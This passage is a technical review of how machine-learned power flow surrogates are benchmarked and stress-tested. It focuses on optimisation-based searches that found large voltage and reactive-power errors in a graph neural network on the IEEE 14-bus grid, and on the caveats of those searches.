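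Outages are easier to test exhaustively because there is a finite list of them. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) reports a test of all 166 single-line outages on the 118-bus grid. For a surrogate left unchanged after training, the errors had a heavy upper tail, and some outages made the error ten or more times larger. An average over a random selection of outages would have hidden these differences. But the list grows quickly when more than one line can fail, since 166 lines make 13,695 pairs and 748,660 triples. PFΔ's 2,000 ordinary N-2 test cases on this grid could include at most about 15% of the pairs, and each pair appears with very few load patterns.

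### Spreading the points out

If random points cluster, one remedy is to place them deliberately. Ventura Nadal and Chevalier (2022), in *Optimization-Based Exploration of the Feasible Power Flow Space for Rapid Data Collection*, start from any operating point that satisfies the power flow equations and all equipment limits. They then use a solver to find the allowed point furthest from it, then the point furthest from both, and so on for 300 rounds. Distance can be defined in many ways when a point has dozens of coordinates, so they compared 40 formulas for it.

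To judge the results, the researchers needed a nearly complete map of the allowed region. They divided each generator's voltage range into intervals and searched every resulting box for solutions. Usually fewer than 2% of the boxes contained any. The search found 4.5 million solutions across five grids with 3 to 57 buses. The main score for each formula was the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between a point in one set and its nearest neighbour in the other. A low score means that no part of the mapped region is far from a sampled point. For voltage magnitudes, formulas based on the logarithm of the distance covered the region best.

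The Hausdorff distance is a better measure of coverage than the number of cases, because 10,000 points crowded into one corner would still score badly. But it has practical limits, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of generators. If each range is cut in two, five generators give 32 boxes and twenty give more than a million. Ventura Nadal and Chevalier therefore intend the exhaustive map only for small systems. The solver also finds local optima, so the point it returns may not be the furthest.

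A bigger drawback for stress-testing is that every point is within the equipment limits, so the surrogate cannot wrongly classify any of them as safe. The procedure also does not take the surrogate into account. Evenly spaced points leave smaller gaps where a large error could go undetected, but they do not show whether the gaps contain one.

### What the 2026 benchmarks test

Most of the new benchmarks concern AC optimal power flow. LUMINA-Bench, the test suite in *LUMINA*, uses grids of 30 to 2,000 buses and draws on a collection with 300,000 feasible cases per grid. It has four tasks: training on one grid, training on several together, predicting for a grid withheld from training, and adapting to a new grid with limited data. The withheld-grid task is difficult. One network trained on the 30- and 57-bus grids had a constraint-violation score of 26.3 on the 118-bus grid, while another,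 whose training objective penalises violations, scored 0.9.

In LUMINA-Bench, errors also generally grow with total load, and they are larger at buses with many connections (a correlation of 0.51). The headline scores are averages over the test cases, so one very large error can barely change them. If 9,999 cases score 0.1 and one scores 100, the average is 0.11. The suite has no category for cases near the voltage stability limit. Its cases all come from solved optimisation problems, so it can't test how a power flow surrogate handles unusual generator settings.

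*ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) tests models on load distributions that differ from the training data. It concludes that the models mostly learn statistical patterns from that data, not the physics, and that stress tests with heavy load and congestion are essential before anyone relies on them. It also finds that extra training data improved predictions without a matching fall in constraint violations. In the AC tests, reactive power violations remained the largest for every method, even with 35,000 training cases.

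In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, then checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) applied this method to four models, including LUMINA, using 53 versions of each of 50 cases per training run. It scored each case by its worst version and reported medians, 95th percentiles and maxima. No prediction satisfied the constraints to within 10⁻⁶. The maxima are useful, but they cover only a predetermined list of inputs.

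For power flow itself, *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) examines whether surrogates handle unfamiliar conditions better when their training data is more varied or when parts of the network structure are randomly dropped during training. None of these benchmarks reports the largest error over a whole range of inputs. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) try to bound that error in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*.

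### Do rare inputs deserve equal weight?

A utility engineer could reasonably object that if six generators are never all at the bottom of their voltage ranges at once, an error there does no harm, and a surrogate that gives up accuracy on ordinary days to fix it has become worse. CANOS-PF lost accuracy on ordinary cases when it was trained only on hard ones. On this view, a surrogate should be scored by expected harm, which is how often each input occurs multiplied by the harm a wrong answer would do.

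The principle seems right, but it doesn't justify relying on an ordinary test set. A plain average weights inputs by how often the generating program produces them, regardless of how much harm an error would cause. A sensible weighting might put more emphasis on the heatwaves and storms that are rarest in the data, and on the errors that an optimiser would keep selecting.

PFΔ also provides varied cases but little information about how often they would occur in practice. *gridfm-datakit-v1* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2025), which compares several programs for generating power flow data, reports that PFΔ has diverse loads but neither uses real load profiles nor preserves the correlation between nearby loads. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on PFΔ could therefore correspond to a much higher or lower rate in a control room.

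How often a bad input occurs matters most after someone has found it and must decide what to do about it. If it resembles states in the operator's own records, or settings that a dispatch program might choose, it deserves attention even if it rarely appears in a synthetic dataset. If it requires a combination that operating rules forbid, the operator can exclude it by narrowing the allowed range. Either decision requires finding the bad input first, and a random test set may never contain it.

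## How is a damaging input found?

An engineer finds a damaging input by writing the surrogate's error as a formula and running an optimisation program that maximises it over the allowed inputs. Parker sets this up as two problems. The maximum-error search looks for the input at which one chosen output is furthest from its true value. The smallest-change search starts from a known input and looks for the smallest change that makes the surrogate predict a safe value when the true value breaks a limit.

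### The two problems

The maximum-error search is

maximise aᵢ − bᵢ
subject to a = NN(x), b = PF(x), L ≤ x ≤ U.

The smallest-change search is

minimise ‖x − x₀‖₁
subject to a = NN(x), b = PF(x), aᵢ ≥ ℓ, bᵢ ≤ ℓ − δ, L ≤ x ≤ U.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The inputs, which are the known quantities at every bus |
| NN, a | The surrogate, and the outputs it predicts |
| PF, b | The power flow solution, and the true outputs |
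| i | The one output under attack, such as the voltage at bus 12 |
| L, U | The lowest and highest allowed value of each input |
| x₀ | A solved case from the training data |
| ‖x − x₀‖₁ | The sum of the absolute changes in all the inputs |
| ℓ | The lower limit on the output |
| δ | The margin by which the true value must break the limit |

Solving the first problem finds predictions that are too high, and minimising the same difference finds predictions that are too low. Parker does both for every bus. The attacked output is the voltage magnitude at PQ buses and the reactive power at the others.

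In the second problem, the margin δ excludes cases where the violation is too small to matter, such as a predicted voltage of 0.9400 p.u. and a true voltage of 0.9399 p.u. On the 14-bus grid, ℓ is 0.94 p.u. and δ is 0.04 p.u.

Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to concentrate the changes in a few inputs, which makes the result easier to interpret. But the sum weights all per-unit changes equally. A change of 0.1 p.u. in a generator's active power is 10 megawatts on the usual base and fairly routine. The same per-unit change in its voltage setting is large, yet it adds the same amount to the sum. The search will therefore tend to alter voltage settings, and the smallest change it finds is not necessarily the most likely to occur.

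### Which inputs may vary

Parker fixes the loads, on the grounds that an operator doesn't control them. They stay at their standard values in the maximum-error search and at the values in x₀ in the smallest-change search. The reference bus is fixed at an angle of zero and a voltage of 1.0 p.u. That leaves the active power and voltage settings at the four PV buses, so at most eight numbers can change. (Some of the reported results also lower the voltage at bus 1, which is normally the reference bus of this grid, so the restriction may not have applied in every run.)

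The bounds L and U come from the published test case. They apply to each input separately, so they allow combinations that an operator's rules might forbid. The formulation also places no equipment limits on the true outputs, so a solution may require more reactive power than a generator can supply.

Parker expects that there would be worse inputs if the loads and line data could vary too. Letting more quantities vary can't lower the true maximum, because every input allowed before is still allowed.

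The largest error found can depend as much on the bounds set on the input as on the surrogate. For the two-bus grid, the straight-line surrogate fitted at loads of 0 and 0.5 p.u. predicts a voltage of 1 − 0.2254Q. Its largest error is 0.13 p.u. if the load may go up to 1.2 p.u., but 0.22 p.u. if the load may go up to the nose at 1.25 p.u.

### Why the true equations belong inside the search

Attacks on image classifiers usually treat the correct answer as fixed, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. In power flow, the correct answer changes with the input. Suppose a search on the two-bus grid starts at a load of 0.5, where the true voltage is 0.887, and keeps 0.887 as the correct answer. It will move toward the highest predicted voltage, stop at a load of zero and return an error of 0.113, even though the surrogate is exactly right there.

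Including the power flow equations in the optimization problem gives the solver the slopes of both the surrogate's prediction and the true answer, so it can change the input in a direction that increases the error. An engineer could instead generate many candidate inputs and solve the power flow for each one afterwards. That would give correct errors but wouldn't show which direction makes them larger.

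This requires the true answer to behave like a function of the input. *Cross-layer Design for Real-Time Grid Operation* (2021) states suitable conditions for this, namely that each input has one high-voltage solution and that the Jacobian is invertible there. Under these conditions, a small change in the input produces a small, computable change in the solution. In the two-bus grid, the true voltage changes by −1/(10V − 5) per unit of extra load, which is about −0.45 at a load of 1. The surrogate's slope is always −0.2254, so its error grows by about 0.22 per unit of load at that point.

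Putting the equations inside the search also excludes inputs for which they have no solution. At a load of 1.3, the straight-line surrogate predicts a voltage of 0.71 although no steady state exists. Neither search can find this mistake, which may be the surrogate's most dangerous.

### How a solver handles both at once

Parker solves these problems with IPOPT, a widely used interior-point program. An interior-point method adjusts the inputs, the predictions and the grid's voltages together:

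1. Guess values for all the variables. They don't yet have to satisfy the equations.
2. Evaluate the network and the power balance equations at the guess, along with their derivatives.
3. Solve one linear system for a step that reduces the mismatch in the equations and improves the objective.
4. Shorten the step if it would cross a bound. A penalty that grows steeply near each bound keeps the variables inside, and the program gradually weakens it so that they can end up very close to the edge.
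5. Repeat until the equations hold within a tolerance and no small step brings further improvement.

Parker used a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, accepted 10⁻⁴ where the solver could do no better, and stopped after 500 iterations.

The power flow equations are short formulas that a solver can handle directly, but a neural network with 7.5 million parameters is harder to include. *MathOptAI.jl* (Dowson, Parker and Bent, 2025) describes a software library that offers three ways to do it. The full-space method creates a variable for every intermediate value in the network. The reduced-space method combines the layers into one very long formula. The gray-box method, which Parker used, leaves the network in PyTorch, the software that trained it. For any input, PyTorch returns the outputs and their first and second derivatives, but the solver has no access to the intermediate layers.

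Second derivatives could take a lot of computation, because each output has its own matrix of them. The solver uses only a weighted sum of these matrices, with weights that change at every iteration. Dowson and colleagues therefore add a final layer that computes the weighted sum of the network's outputs, and differentiate that single number.

The gray-box method also makes it easy to run the network on a graphics processor (GPU). *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (Parker, Dowson and colleagues, 2025) times the options on a 37-bus dispatch problem, in which the embedded network predicts how far the grid's frequency would fall after the loss of a generator.

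| Network parameters | Full-space | Gray box, ordinary processor | Gray box with GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 578,000 | 399 s | 5 s | 3 s |
| 4 million | 8,858 s | 3 s | 1 s |
| 68 million | unsolved after 5 hours | 37 s | 2 s |

For a network with 592 million parameters, the gray-box solve took 144 seconds on the ordinary processor and three seconds with the GPU. The full-space method is slow because the matrix in step 3 gains roughly one entry per network parameter. In the gray-box method, that matrix stays the same size however large the network is.

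These were plain layered networks with smooth units, and a graph network seems harder to differentiate. Parker reports that on CANOS-PF the maximum-error search took an average of 92 seconds and 168 iterations, and the smallest-change search took 14 seconds and 25 iterations, or about 0.55 seconds per iteration for both. Iterations on the 592-million-parameter network took 0.08 seconds each on an older GPU, although that network is about 80 times larger than CANOS-PF. How well the searches scale to bigger grids will depend on the time per iteration.

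The gray-box method hides the network's formulas from the solver, and a global solver needs them to prove that no better answer exists. IPOPT is a local solver that compares a point only with its neighbours, so it can't prove an upper bound on the error.

### Kinks

IPOPT is designed for functions whose slopes change smoothly, but CANOS-PF contains many ReLU units, which return max(0, z). The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 for negative z to 1 for positive z.

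If the error near its peak behaves like −|z|, for example, which two ReLU units can produce, its slope is 1 on the left of the peak and −1 on the right. The slope is never close to zero, so a solver that tests for a near-zero slope may never detect the peak. The second derivative is zero on both sides, so it doesn't indicate how far to step, and the solver may jump back and forth across the peak.

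Parker acknowledges that CANOS-PF violates IPOPT's assumptions and finds it surprising that 87 of the 118 searches, or 74%, converged. A search converged if the solver stopped at a point that satisfies the constraints, which need not be a peak. Such a point is enough to show that an error exists. The surrogate may still have large errors at the buses where the other 31 searches failed, since a kink could have stopped the solver before it reached one.

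Other researchers have had trouble with kinks too. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) found that embedding a ReLU network directly was fast but led to convergence difficulties. In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026) found that kinks could stall or destabilise IPOPT, and replaced each ReLU with a smooth curve. One such curve is (z + √(z² + ε))/2 for a small constant ε. With ε = 0.0001, it returns 0.005 at z = 0 instead of 0. Such differences can build up through many layers, so anyone who attacks a smoothed surrogate should check the resulting input on the original surrogate.

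Another option is to write each ReLU as a set of smooth conditions. Its output y equals its input z plus s, where y and s are both at least zero and their product is at most zero, so one of them must be zero. *LEVIS* (2024) lets the product be as large as about 0.00001, which helps the solver converge. In the 2021 comparison, a formulation of this kind was generally faster than one with yes-or-no variables and often came close to the best answer, but sometimes missed it. It needs extra variables for every ReLU, so it can't use the gray box and would probably be very slow for a network the size of CANOS-PF.

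### Attacking the two-bus grid

On the two-bus grid, the straight-line surrogate's predictions are slightly too low at loads below 0.5 and too high above 0.5. Below 0.5, the gap is widest at a load of about 0.27, where it reaches 0.0036 p.u. Suppose the load can be anywhere from 0 to 1.2, and a simple search for over-prediction always moves in the direction in which aᵢ − bᵢ increases.

| Starting load | Slope of the error | Load where the search stops | Over-prediction found |
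|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.017 | 0 | none |
| 0.20 | −0.007 | 0 | none |
| 0.30 | +0.004 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | +0.108 | 1.2 | 0.13 |

When the search starts from a load below about 0.27, it moves towards zero load, where the surrogate is exact, and finds no over-prediction. The search has worked correctly, because no load near zero gives one. An engineer who ran it only from a load of 0.2 might conclude that the surrogate never predicts too high a voltage.

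A search for under-prediction is more reliable. It reaches the gap of 0.0036 from any starting point because the error curve has only one valley. We can see this only because the formula is simple enough to plot. The error of a large network could have any number of peaks and valleys.

In this example, the smallest-change search starts from a load of 0.5, with a voltage limit of 0.75 p.u. and a margin of 0.04. The surrogate predicts a voltage of at least 0.75 for loads up to 1.109, but the true voltage is at most 0.71, the limit minus the margin, for loads of 1.030 or more. Any load from 1.030 to 1.109 is therefore a false "safe". The nearest to the starting load is 1.030, a change of 0.53, where the surrogate predicts 0.768 and the true voltage is 0.71.

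With a limit of 0.94 and the same margin, no such load exists, because the surrogate already predicts a violation by the time the true voltage has fallen to 0.90. The highest limit at which this surrogate gives a false "safe" with that margin is about 0.787. The result of a smallest-change search therefore applies only to the limit and margin used, so a surrogate that passes at one limit may fail at another.

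### What a local search proves

If a search returns an allowed input with a true error of 0.13, the largest error is at least 0.13, even if the solver stopped early or missed a higher peak. If a search finds no error above 0.13, a larger one may still exist.

Dawson and Fan (2023) show in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help* that a failed search can be misleading. They tested generator settings for a 14-bus grid rather than a surrogate. One program chose the settings, a second searched for the line outages that would do the most damage, and the two alternated until neither could improve. The final settings withstood all ten outages the second program had found. Dawson and Fan then drew a million random outages, and 17.7% of them did more damage than the worst of the ten.

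That figure probably exaggerates how often a search on a fixed surrogate would fail, because the first program had adapted its settings to those particular ten outages, whereas a surrogate doesn't change during testing. Still, either search could settle on a local optimum.

The remedy is to add a random displacement to each step up the slope towards worse outages, and sometimes to reject the move. The randomness lets the search leave a minor peak. On the two-bus grid, the dip that traps the uphill search is only 0.0036 deep, so a little randomness would carry it across. None of the million random outages was worse than the worst one this method predicted, but that doesn't prove there is no worse outage, since a random sample can miss a rare one. The runs took 142 seconds on the 14-bus grid and 1,438 seconds on a 57-bus grid.

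A precaution that takes less computation is to repeat the local search from many starting points. On the two-bus grid, about 22% of searches started at random between 0 and 1.2 miss the large error, so the chance that ten in a row miss it is less than one in a million. But this calculation depends on knowing what fraction of starts lead to the large error. If only one in a thousand did, a hundred searches would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

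### Are simpler methods good enough?

Random sampling would work well on the two-bus grid. About 4% of loads between 0 and 1.2 give an error above 0.1 p.u., so a hundred random loads would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling also needs no derivatives and is unaffected by kinks. On a larger grid, though, it can easily miss a rare combination of settings.

In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) compared optimisation with random sampling on a related problem. Their networks select which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk, and they searched for conditions in which those selections leave the most demand unserved. On grids of up to 118 buses, with networks of up to about 10 million parameters, optimisation always found more unserved demand than random sampling.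 Like Parker, they used MathOptAI.jl and IPOPT, but their networks have smooth units, so the result may not carry over fully to a ReLU network.

Plain gradient steps fall between the two. At each step, the program solves the power flow, computes the gradient of the error with respect to the inputs, moves each input slightly in the direction that increases the error, and clips any input that exceeds its bounds. The method is simple, and every point it visits is a real power flow solution. It suits the maximum-error search better than the smallest-change search, which also has to satisfy limits on the outputs. An interior-point method handles such limits directly, but it doesn't solve the power flow at every step, so it can drift away from the normal solution.

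### Could the search report an error that isn't real?

The solver enforces the constraint b = PF(x) through the power flow equations, which a low-voltage solution also satisfies. Searching for over-prediction even pushes the solver toward such a solution, because a lower "true" voltage makes the error larger.

The two-bus grid shows how a search could end on the wrong branch. If the load may go up to 1.25, the solver can follow the true voltage down to the nose at 0.5 p.u. and continue onto the low-voltage branch. The calculated error then keeps growing as the load falls back to zero. At zero load, where the search ends, the solver gives a "true" voltage of 0 and the reported error is 1.0 p.u., although the surrogate's prediction of 1 is exactly right. Limiting the load to 1.2 blocks this path, but a solver that starts from a poor guess could still land on the wrong branch.

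The smallest-change search can fail in the same way. At the starting load of 0.5, the low-voltage solution is 0.113 p.u., below 0.71, and the surrogate predicts 0.887. Both output conditions hold with the input unchanged, so the solver could report a smallest change of zero.

The state with zero voltage at zero load is what Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) call a "short circuit" solution in *On Distribution Patterns of Power Flow Solutions*. It can occur at any PQ bus with no net injection, such as bus 7 of the 14-bus grid. The power balance holds because zero voltage times any current is zero, but current flows into the bus with no path out. Wu and colleagues found at least 6,849 such solutions for a 30-bus grid at 10% of its normal load, and they suggest adding a tiny injection, such as 10⁻⁵ p.u., at each of these buses. In the two-bus grid, a load of that size would only raise the false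 voltage from 0 to about 0.000002, so a search would also need a lower bound on the voltages.

The most obvious check is to solve the power flow again at the reported input from a flat start. *Recent Advances in Computational Methods for the Power Flow Equations* (Mehta, 2015) explains that the usual methods often find the normal solution because a wide range of starting guesses leads to it. *Toward Topologically Based Upper Bounds on the Number of Power Flow Solutions* (2015) likewise states that a flat start often leads to this solution.

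Newton's method still needs a good starting guess. Simpson-Porco ran it on a 118-bus grid without line losses, from 1,000 random sets of starting voltages at each of several spreads. It reached the normal solution 98% of the time when the starting voltages were within 5% of nominal, 53% of the time within 10%, and 3% of the time within 20%. His own fixed-point method succeeded at least 99% of the time, even when the starting voltages varied by up to 90%.

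Re-solving the power flow is less reliable near the nose. In an example from *Embedding AC Power Flow in the Complex Plane Part II*, Newton's method reached five different solutions, or none, for power values at one bus that all round to 1.042 p.u. A more careful check starts from a trusted case, such as x₀, and changes the inputs to the reported ones in small steps, starting each solve from the previous solution. If the Jacobian stays well away from singular and the path ends at the reported state, the error is real. If the path enters a region without solutions, another route may avoid it.

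Wu and colleagues found that, at light load, usually only one solution had every voltage above 0.9 p.u. Solutions that meet this test are probably normal, although the three-bus grid that exports reactive power is a known exception. The test doesn't apply to results from the smallest-change search on the 14-bus grid, because that search requires a true voltage of 0.90 p.u. or less.

For a grid this small, one can list every power flow solution. Mehta, Nguyen and Turitsyn (2014) do this in *Numerical Polynomial Homotopy Continuation Method to Locate All The Power Flow Solutions*. They start from a simpler set of equations with known solutions and gradually turn it into the power flow equations, following each solution as it moves. The 14-bus case took about two hours on 64 processors. At that speed, checking Parker's 87 adversarial inputs would take about a week.

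Parker does not describe any of these checks, but the voltage results look genuine. In the smallest-change search, the true voltages average 0.90 for every starting case, which is the required level. This would be expected if the solver had lowered the normal solution until it just met the condition, whereas a low-voltage solution would usually be far below that level. The largest voltage error, 0.08 p.u., is also small compared with the errors a wrong branch tends to produce. The reactive power errors are harder to judge from their size, because a low-voltage solution elsewhere in the grid could also make a generator's reactive power very large. Re-solving from a flat start would check them with little computation.

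## How large were the errors found in a graph neural network on a 14-bus grid?

The largest errors that Parker found in a CANOS-PF surrogate of the 14-bus grid were 3.7 p.u. in reactive power and 0.08 p.u. in voltage magnitude. A second set of searches found 64 inputs for which the surrogate predicted an acceptable voltage although the true voltage was well below the lower limit. Each of those searches started from one of the surrogate's training cases.

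Parker trained the surrogate on 48,600 solved cases from PFΔ. The grid is intact in all of these cases and throughout the searches, so an unfamiliar layout can't explain the errors. Each search keeps the loads fixed and changes only the generators' active power and voltage settings.

| | Maximum-error search | Smallest-change search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 28 (two for each of 14 buses) | 90 (nine PQ buses, ten training cases) |
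| Converged | 23 | 64 |
| Average time per converged run | 92 s | 14 s |
| Result | Errors up to 3.7 p.u. in reactive power and 0.08 p.u. in voltage | Predicted voltage at least 0.94 p.u., true voltage at most 0.90 p.u. |

The 87 converged runs took about 50 minutes in total on an Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU. Even if every failed run used its full 500 iterations, the whole experiment would take little more than three hours. On a grid this small, an engineer could repeat the experiment for each new version of a surrogate.

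### The errors in physical units

One p.u. of power on this grid is 100 MVA. The header of caseformat's *IEEE 14 bus test case*, a copy of the standard data, contains the figure 100.0. The same header entry corresponds to a stated base of 100 MVA in MATPOWER's *Power flow data for IEEE 57 bus test case*, which comes from the same archive.

An error of 3.7 p.u. in reactive power is therefore 370 megavars, about five times the 73.5 megavars that the standard loads on the 14-bus grid draw in total.

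The voltage error of 0.08 p.u. is 8% of nominal, or about 11 kilovolts on a 138-kilovolt line. The test case allows voltages from 0.94 to 1.06 p.u., so the error equals two-thirds of that range. A surrogate with an error that large could predict 0.98 p.u. for a bus that is actually at 0.90.

The reactive power error of 3.7 p.u. is surprisingly large even for a bad surrogate. Reactive power flows between two buses roughly in proportion to the difference in their voltages. Among the PV buses, bus 2 has the strongest connections to its neighbours, so its reactive power can vary the most. A rough calculation from the standard line data, with the reference bus at 1.0 p.u. and the other generator voltages at whichever extremes increase the flow, gives at most about 2.5 p.u. in either direction. A surrogate that always predicted zero would be wrong by no more than that. To be wrong by 3.7 p.u.,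 the surrogate would have to overshoot badly or predict a large flow in the wrong direction. Other possible explanations are that the reference voltage may not have been fixed in that run, or that the solver may have reached a low-voltage solution.

The search generally found larger voltage errors when it looked for overpredictions than when it looked for underpredictions. Parker infers that the surrogate has difficulty where the true voltage is low. At a lower voltage limit, overpredictions produce false "safe" results.

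### How small a change was enough?

In the smallest-change results, the surrogate's voltage was 0.04 to 0.06 p.u. too high. The low end of that range comes from the search, which only accepts gaps of at least 0.04 p.u. The search started from the first ten cases in the training set. Each case led to at least three false "safe" results, and two led to one at each of the nine PQ buses. The input changes totaled about 0.19 p.u. on average, and most results required changing no more than two inputs.

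Parker lists five of the 64 results in detail. In the table, V₆ is the voltage setting at bus 6, and p₂ is the net active power at bus 2.

| Starting case | Bus with the wrong prediction | Total change (p.u.) | Changed inputs, new values (p.u.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.04 | V₆ = 0.97 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.18 | V₂ = 0.94, V₃ = 0.95 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.10 | V₁ = 0.94, V₂ = 0.94, V₆ = 1.03 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.41 | V₂ = 0.94, V₃ = 0.95, V₆ = 0.94, V₈ = 0.94 |
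| 0 | 13 | 1.03 | V₁, V₂, V₃, V₆ and V₈ = 0.94, p₂ = −0.02 |

For bus 12, the search changed only the setting at bus 6, which moved by 0.04 to 0.97. It must have started at 1.01, because 0.93 is outside the allowed range. A line connects bus 6 to bus 12, so lowering the voltage at bus 6 also lowers it at bus 12. If we treat the pair as a two-bus grid, a true voltage of 0.90 at bus 12 after the change implies about 0.94 before it. Bus 12 was therefore already near its limit, and the change pushed it well below. The surrogate still predicted at least 0.94. Either its prediction hardly moved when the setting fell, or it was already too high for this training case.

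For bus 4, the search lowered the voltage settings at buses 2 and 3, which both have lines to bus 4. The settings fell by a total of 0.18 to 0.94 and 0.95, so they had averaged about 1.035 before. Both new settings are allowed, but they leave bus 4 with two low-voltage neighbors. An experienced engineer might suspect a problem at bus 4 without any calculation, since a load bus usually has a lower voltage than the generators that supply it. The surrogate again predicted a voltage of at least 0.94.

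Bus 13 was much harder to attack from the same starting case. The search moved all five generator voltages to their lower limit. Those moves account for at most 0.60 of the total change of 1.03. The rest, at least 0.43, came from the generator at bus 2, whose output changed by at least 43 megawatts.

The size of these changes mainly measures how close the starting case already was to low voltage, so a surrogate with much larger errors could have produced almost the same numbers. For nine of the ten starting cases, the predicted voltage averaged 0.95 or 0.96, above the 0.94 that the search requires. In most runs, the search therefore probably only had to find the smallest change that lowered the true voltage to 0.90, and the surrogate's prediction stayed high without further adjustment.

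The number of converged runs also ranged from three to nine across starting cases. Parker suggests that some training cases are more vulnerable than others, but the solver's difficulty with kinks could also explain the variation. Starting case 8 had the fewest converged runs and the smallest average change, 0.09 p.u., as we would expect if the solver had failed at the buses that needed larger changes.

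### Comparing the adversarial inputs with the training cases

Parker measured the surrogate's errors on the training cases and on all 87 adversarial inputs:

| Inputs | Number | Mean squared error: average | Mean squared error: largest | Power-balance residual: average (p.u.) | Power-balance residual: largest (p.u.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 48,600 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
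| Adversarial | 87 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The average squared error is more than 2,000 times larger on the adversarial inputs than on the training cases. Squaring exaggerates the difference, and taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.84 and 0.017, a ratio of about 50. A voltage magnitude error of 0.08 p.u. adds only 0.0064 when squared, so most of the adversarial error must come from elsewhere, probably from errors in power.

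The largest training errors are suspiciously close to the averages. Rivera and colleagues found that most cases have small errors and a few have much larger ones, so the largest error among 48,600 cases should be far above the average. Parker's training figures are probably averages over batches (Rivera and colleagues used batches of 64), which would smooth out the extremes. If so, the worst single training case could have an error well above 0.0004, and the table does not show how much worse the adversarial inputs are than that case.

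Parker also reports only training errors as the baseline, and these are usually lower than errors on new cases. PFΔ has 2,000 ordinary test cases for the intact 14-bus grid, and running the surrogate on them would show how much of the increase occurs on any unseen input.

### Is the surrogate fragile, or is its training data thin?

The surrogate may be fragile, meaning that it makes large errors after small input changes even where it had plenty of training cases. Or the training set may contain too few low-voltage cases for the surrogate to learn how the grid behaves there. Parker suggests adding training cases with output voltages near the 0.94 limit, which would probably fix a lack of data but might not fix fragility.

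The direction of the errors supports this view. A fragile surrogate would probably err about equally in both directions, whereas one trained on few low-voltage examples would tend to predict voltages closer to the average, because training penalises large errors on common cases more than on rare ones. Rivera and colleagues report a similar pattern on the intact 118-bus grid. The lowest load-bus voltage in the solved cases was 0.693 p.u., while the lowest predicted voltage was 0.726 for CANOS-PF, 0.740 for PowerFlowNet and 0.804 for GNS-S. These minima may come from different cases, but all three predicted minima were too high.

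The maximum-error search may also start in a region with few training cases. It fixes the reference voltage at 1.0 p.u., whereas the program that generated the training cases could set it anywhere from 0.94 to 1.06 p.u. to minimise cost. Higher voltages usually reduce losses, so a reference voltage as low as 1.0 p.u. may be uncommon in the training data.

The low generator settings in the table of selected cases are weaker evidence of why the surrogate fails than they appear. The smallest-change search requires a true voltage of 0.90 or less, and with the loads fixed, the main way to reach that level is to lower the generators' voltages. The search would therefore return settings near 0.94 for almost any surrogate that failed, whatever the reason.

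The thin-data explanation fits the bus 12 result less well, because only one input changed and a setting of 0.97 is not extreme. The training data also contain at least some low settings. For bus 5, the total change was only 0.10, so the settings at buses 1 and 2 averaged no more than 0.99 in the original training case.

Still, 0.04 p.u. is a third of the allowed range of a voltage setting, so it is not comparable to the invisible changes that can fool an image classifier. The surrogate also seems to have responded too little when the true voltage fell, whereas a fooled classifier responds too strongly to a change that should make no difference.

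Sparse training data therefore seems the more likely main cause, although the evidence is indirect. Because PFΔ is public, anyone could count the training cases with a load-bus voltage below 0.90 p.u. and measure how far each adversarial input is from the nearest training case. If the bus 12 input had many close neighbours with similar loads, fragility would become the better explanation. A more direct test would be to retrain the surrogate with extra low-voltage cases and repeat the searches. Parker has not reported doing this.

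### A bug in the training code

The first version of the paper, which Parker submitted on 20 February 2026, gave the largest reactive power error as 3.4 p.u. The revised version gives 3.7 p.u. without explaining the change. The main voltage results are the same in both.

On 26 March 2026, MOSSLab-MIT, which maintains the benchmark's public code (*PFΔ Dataset*), announced that it had fixed a bug in the training objective of CANOS-PF. The term that penalises violations of the physical equations had miscalculated the mismatches in reactive power and line flows. Parker used the benchmark's model code and training script, and the first version of Parker's paper appeared before the fix, so that surrogate was probably trained with the faulty objective.

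It is unclear whether the revised results come from a surrogate trained with the corrected code. If they do, fixing the bug did not remove the large reactive power errors. Otherwise, the bug may have caused part of the 3.7 p.u. error, which would then be weaker evidence about graph networks in general. The training objective also compared the surrogate's outputs with the power flow solutions, so the surrogate still received correct information about reactive power.

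The bug may also have affected the CANOS-PF results that Rivera and colleagues published in 2025. Retraining with the corrected code could improve those results, particularly the power-balance residuals.

### Two inconsistencies in the paper

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the network's parameters. Parker gives it as 0.00001 in the description of the test problem but as 0.0005 in the results section. The larger value is probably correct, because Rivera and colleagues used it for CANOS-PF on the same kind of training data. A rate 50 times smaller might have left the surrogate undertrained.

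Parker also says that the other training choices follow the benchmark, but they differ from the final choices Rivera and colleagues list. Parker's surrogate has 15 rounds of message passing instead of 20, and was trained for 50 passes through the data instead of up to 200. Parker argues that the surrogate is a faithful reproduction because its errors are lower than the published ones, but acknowledges that the comparison is loose. The published residual is for test cases on the 118-bus grid, and the published squared error is for optimal power flow on a 500-bus grid.

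The other inconsistency is in the reference bus voltage, V₁. According to the text, it stays at 1.0 p.u., but it is 0.94 in two of the five selected results. A numbering mix-up seems unlikely, because the other labels (2, 3, 6 and 8) match the PV buses of the standard grid. From starting case 0, the search for bus 4 left V₁ unchanged, while the search for bus 13 moved it to 0.94. The reference voltage was therefore probably free to vary in all the smallest-change runs.

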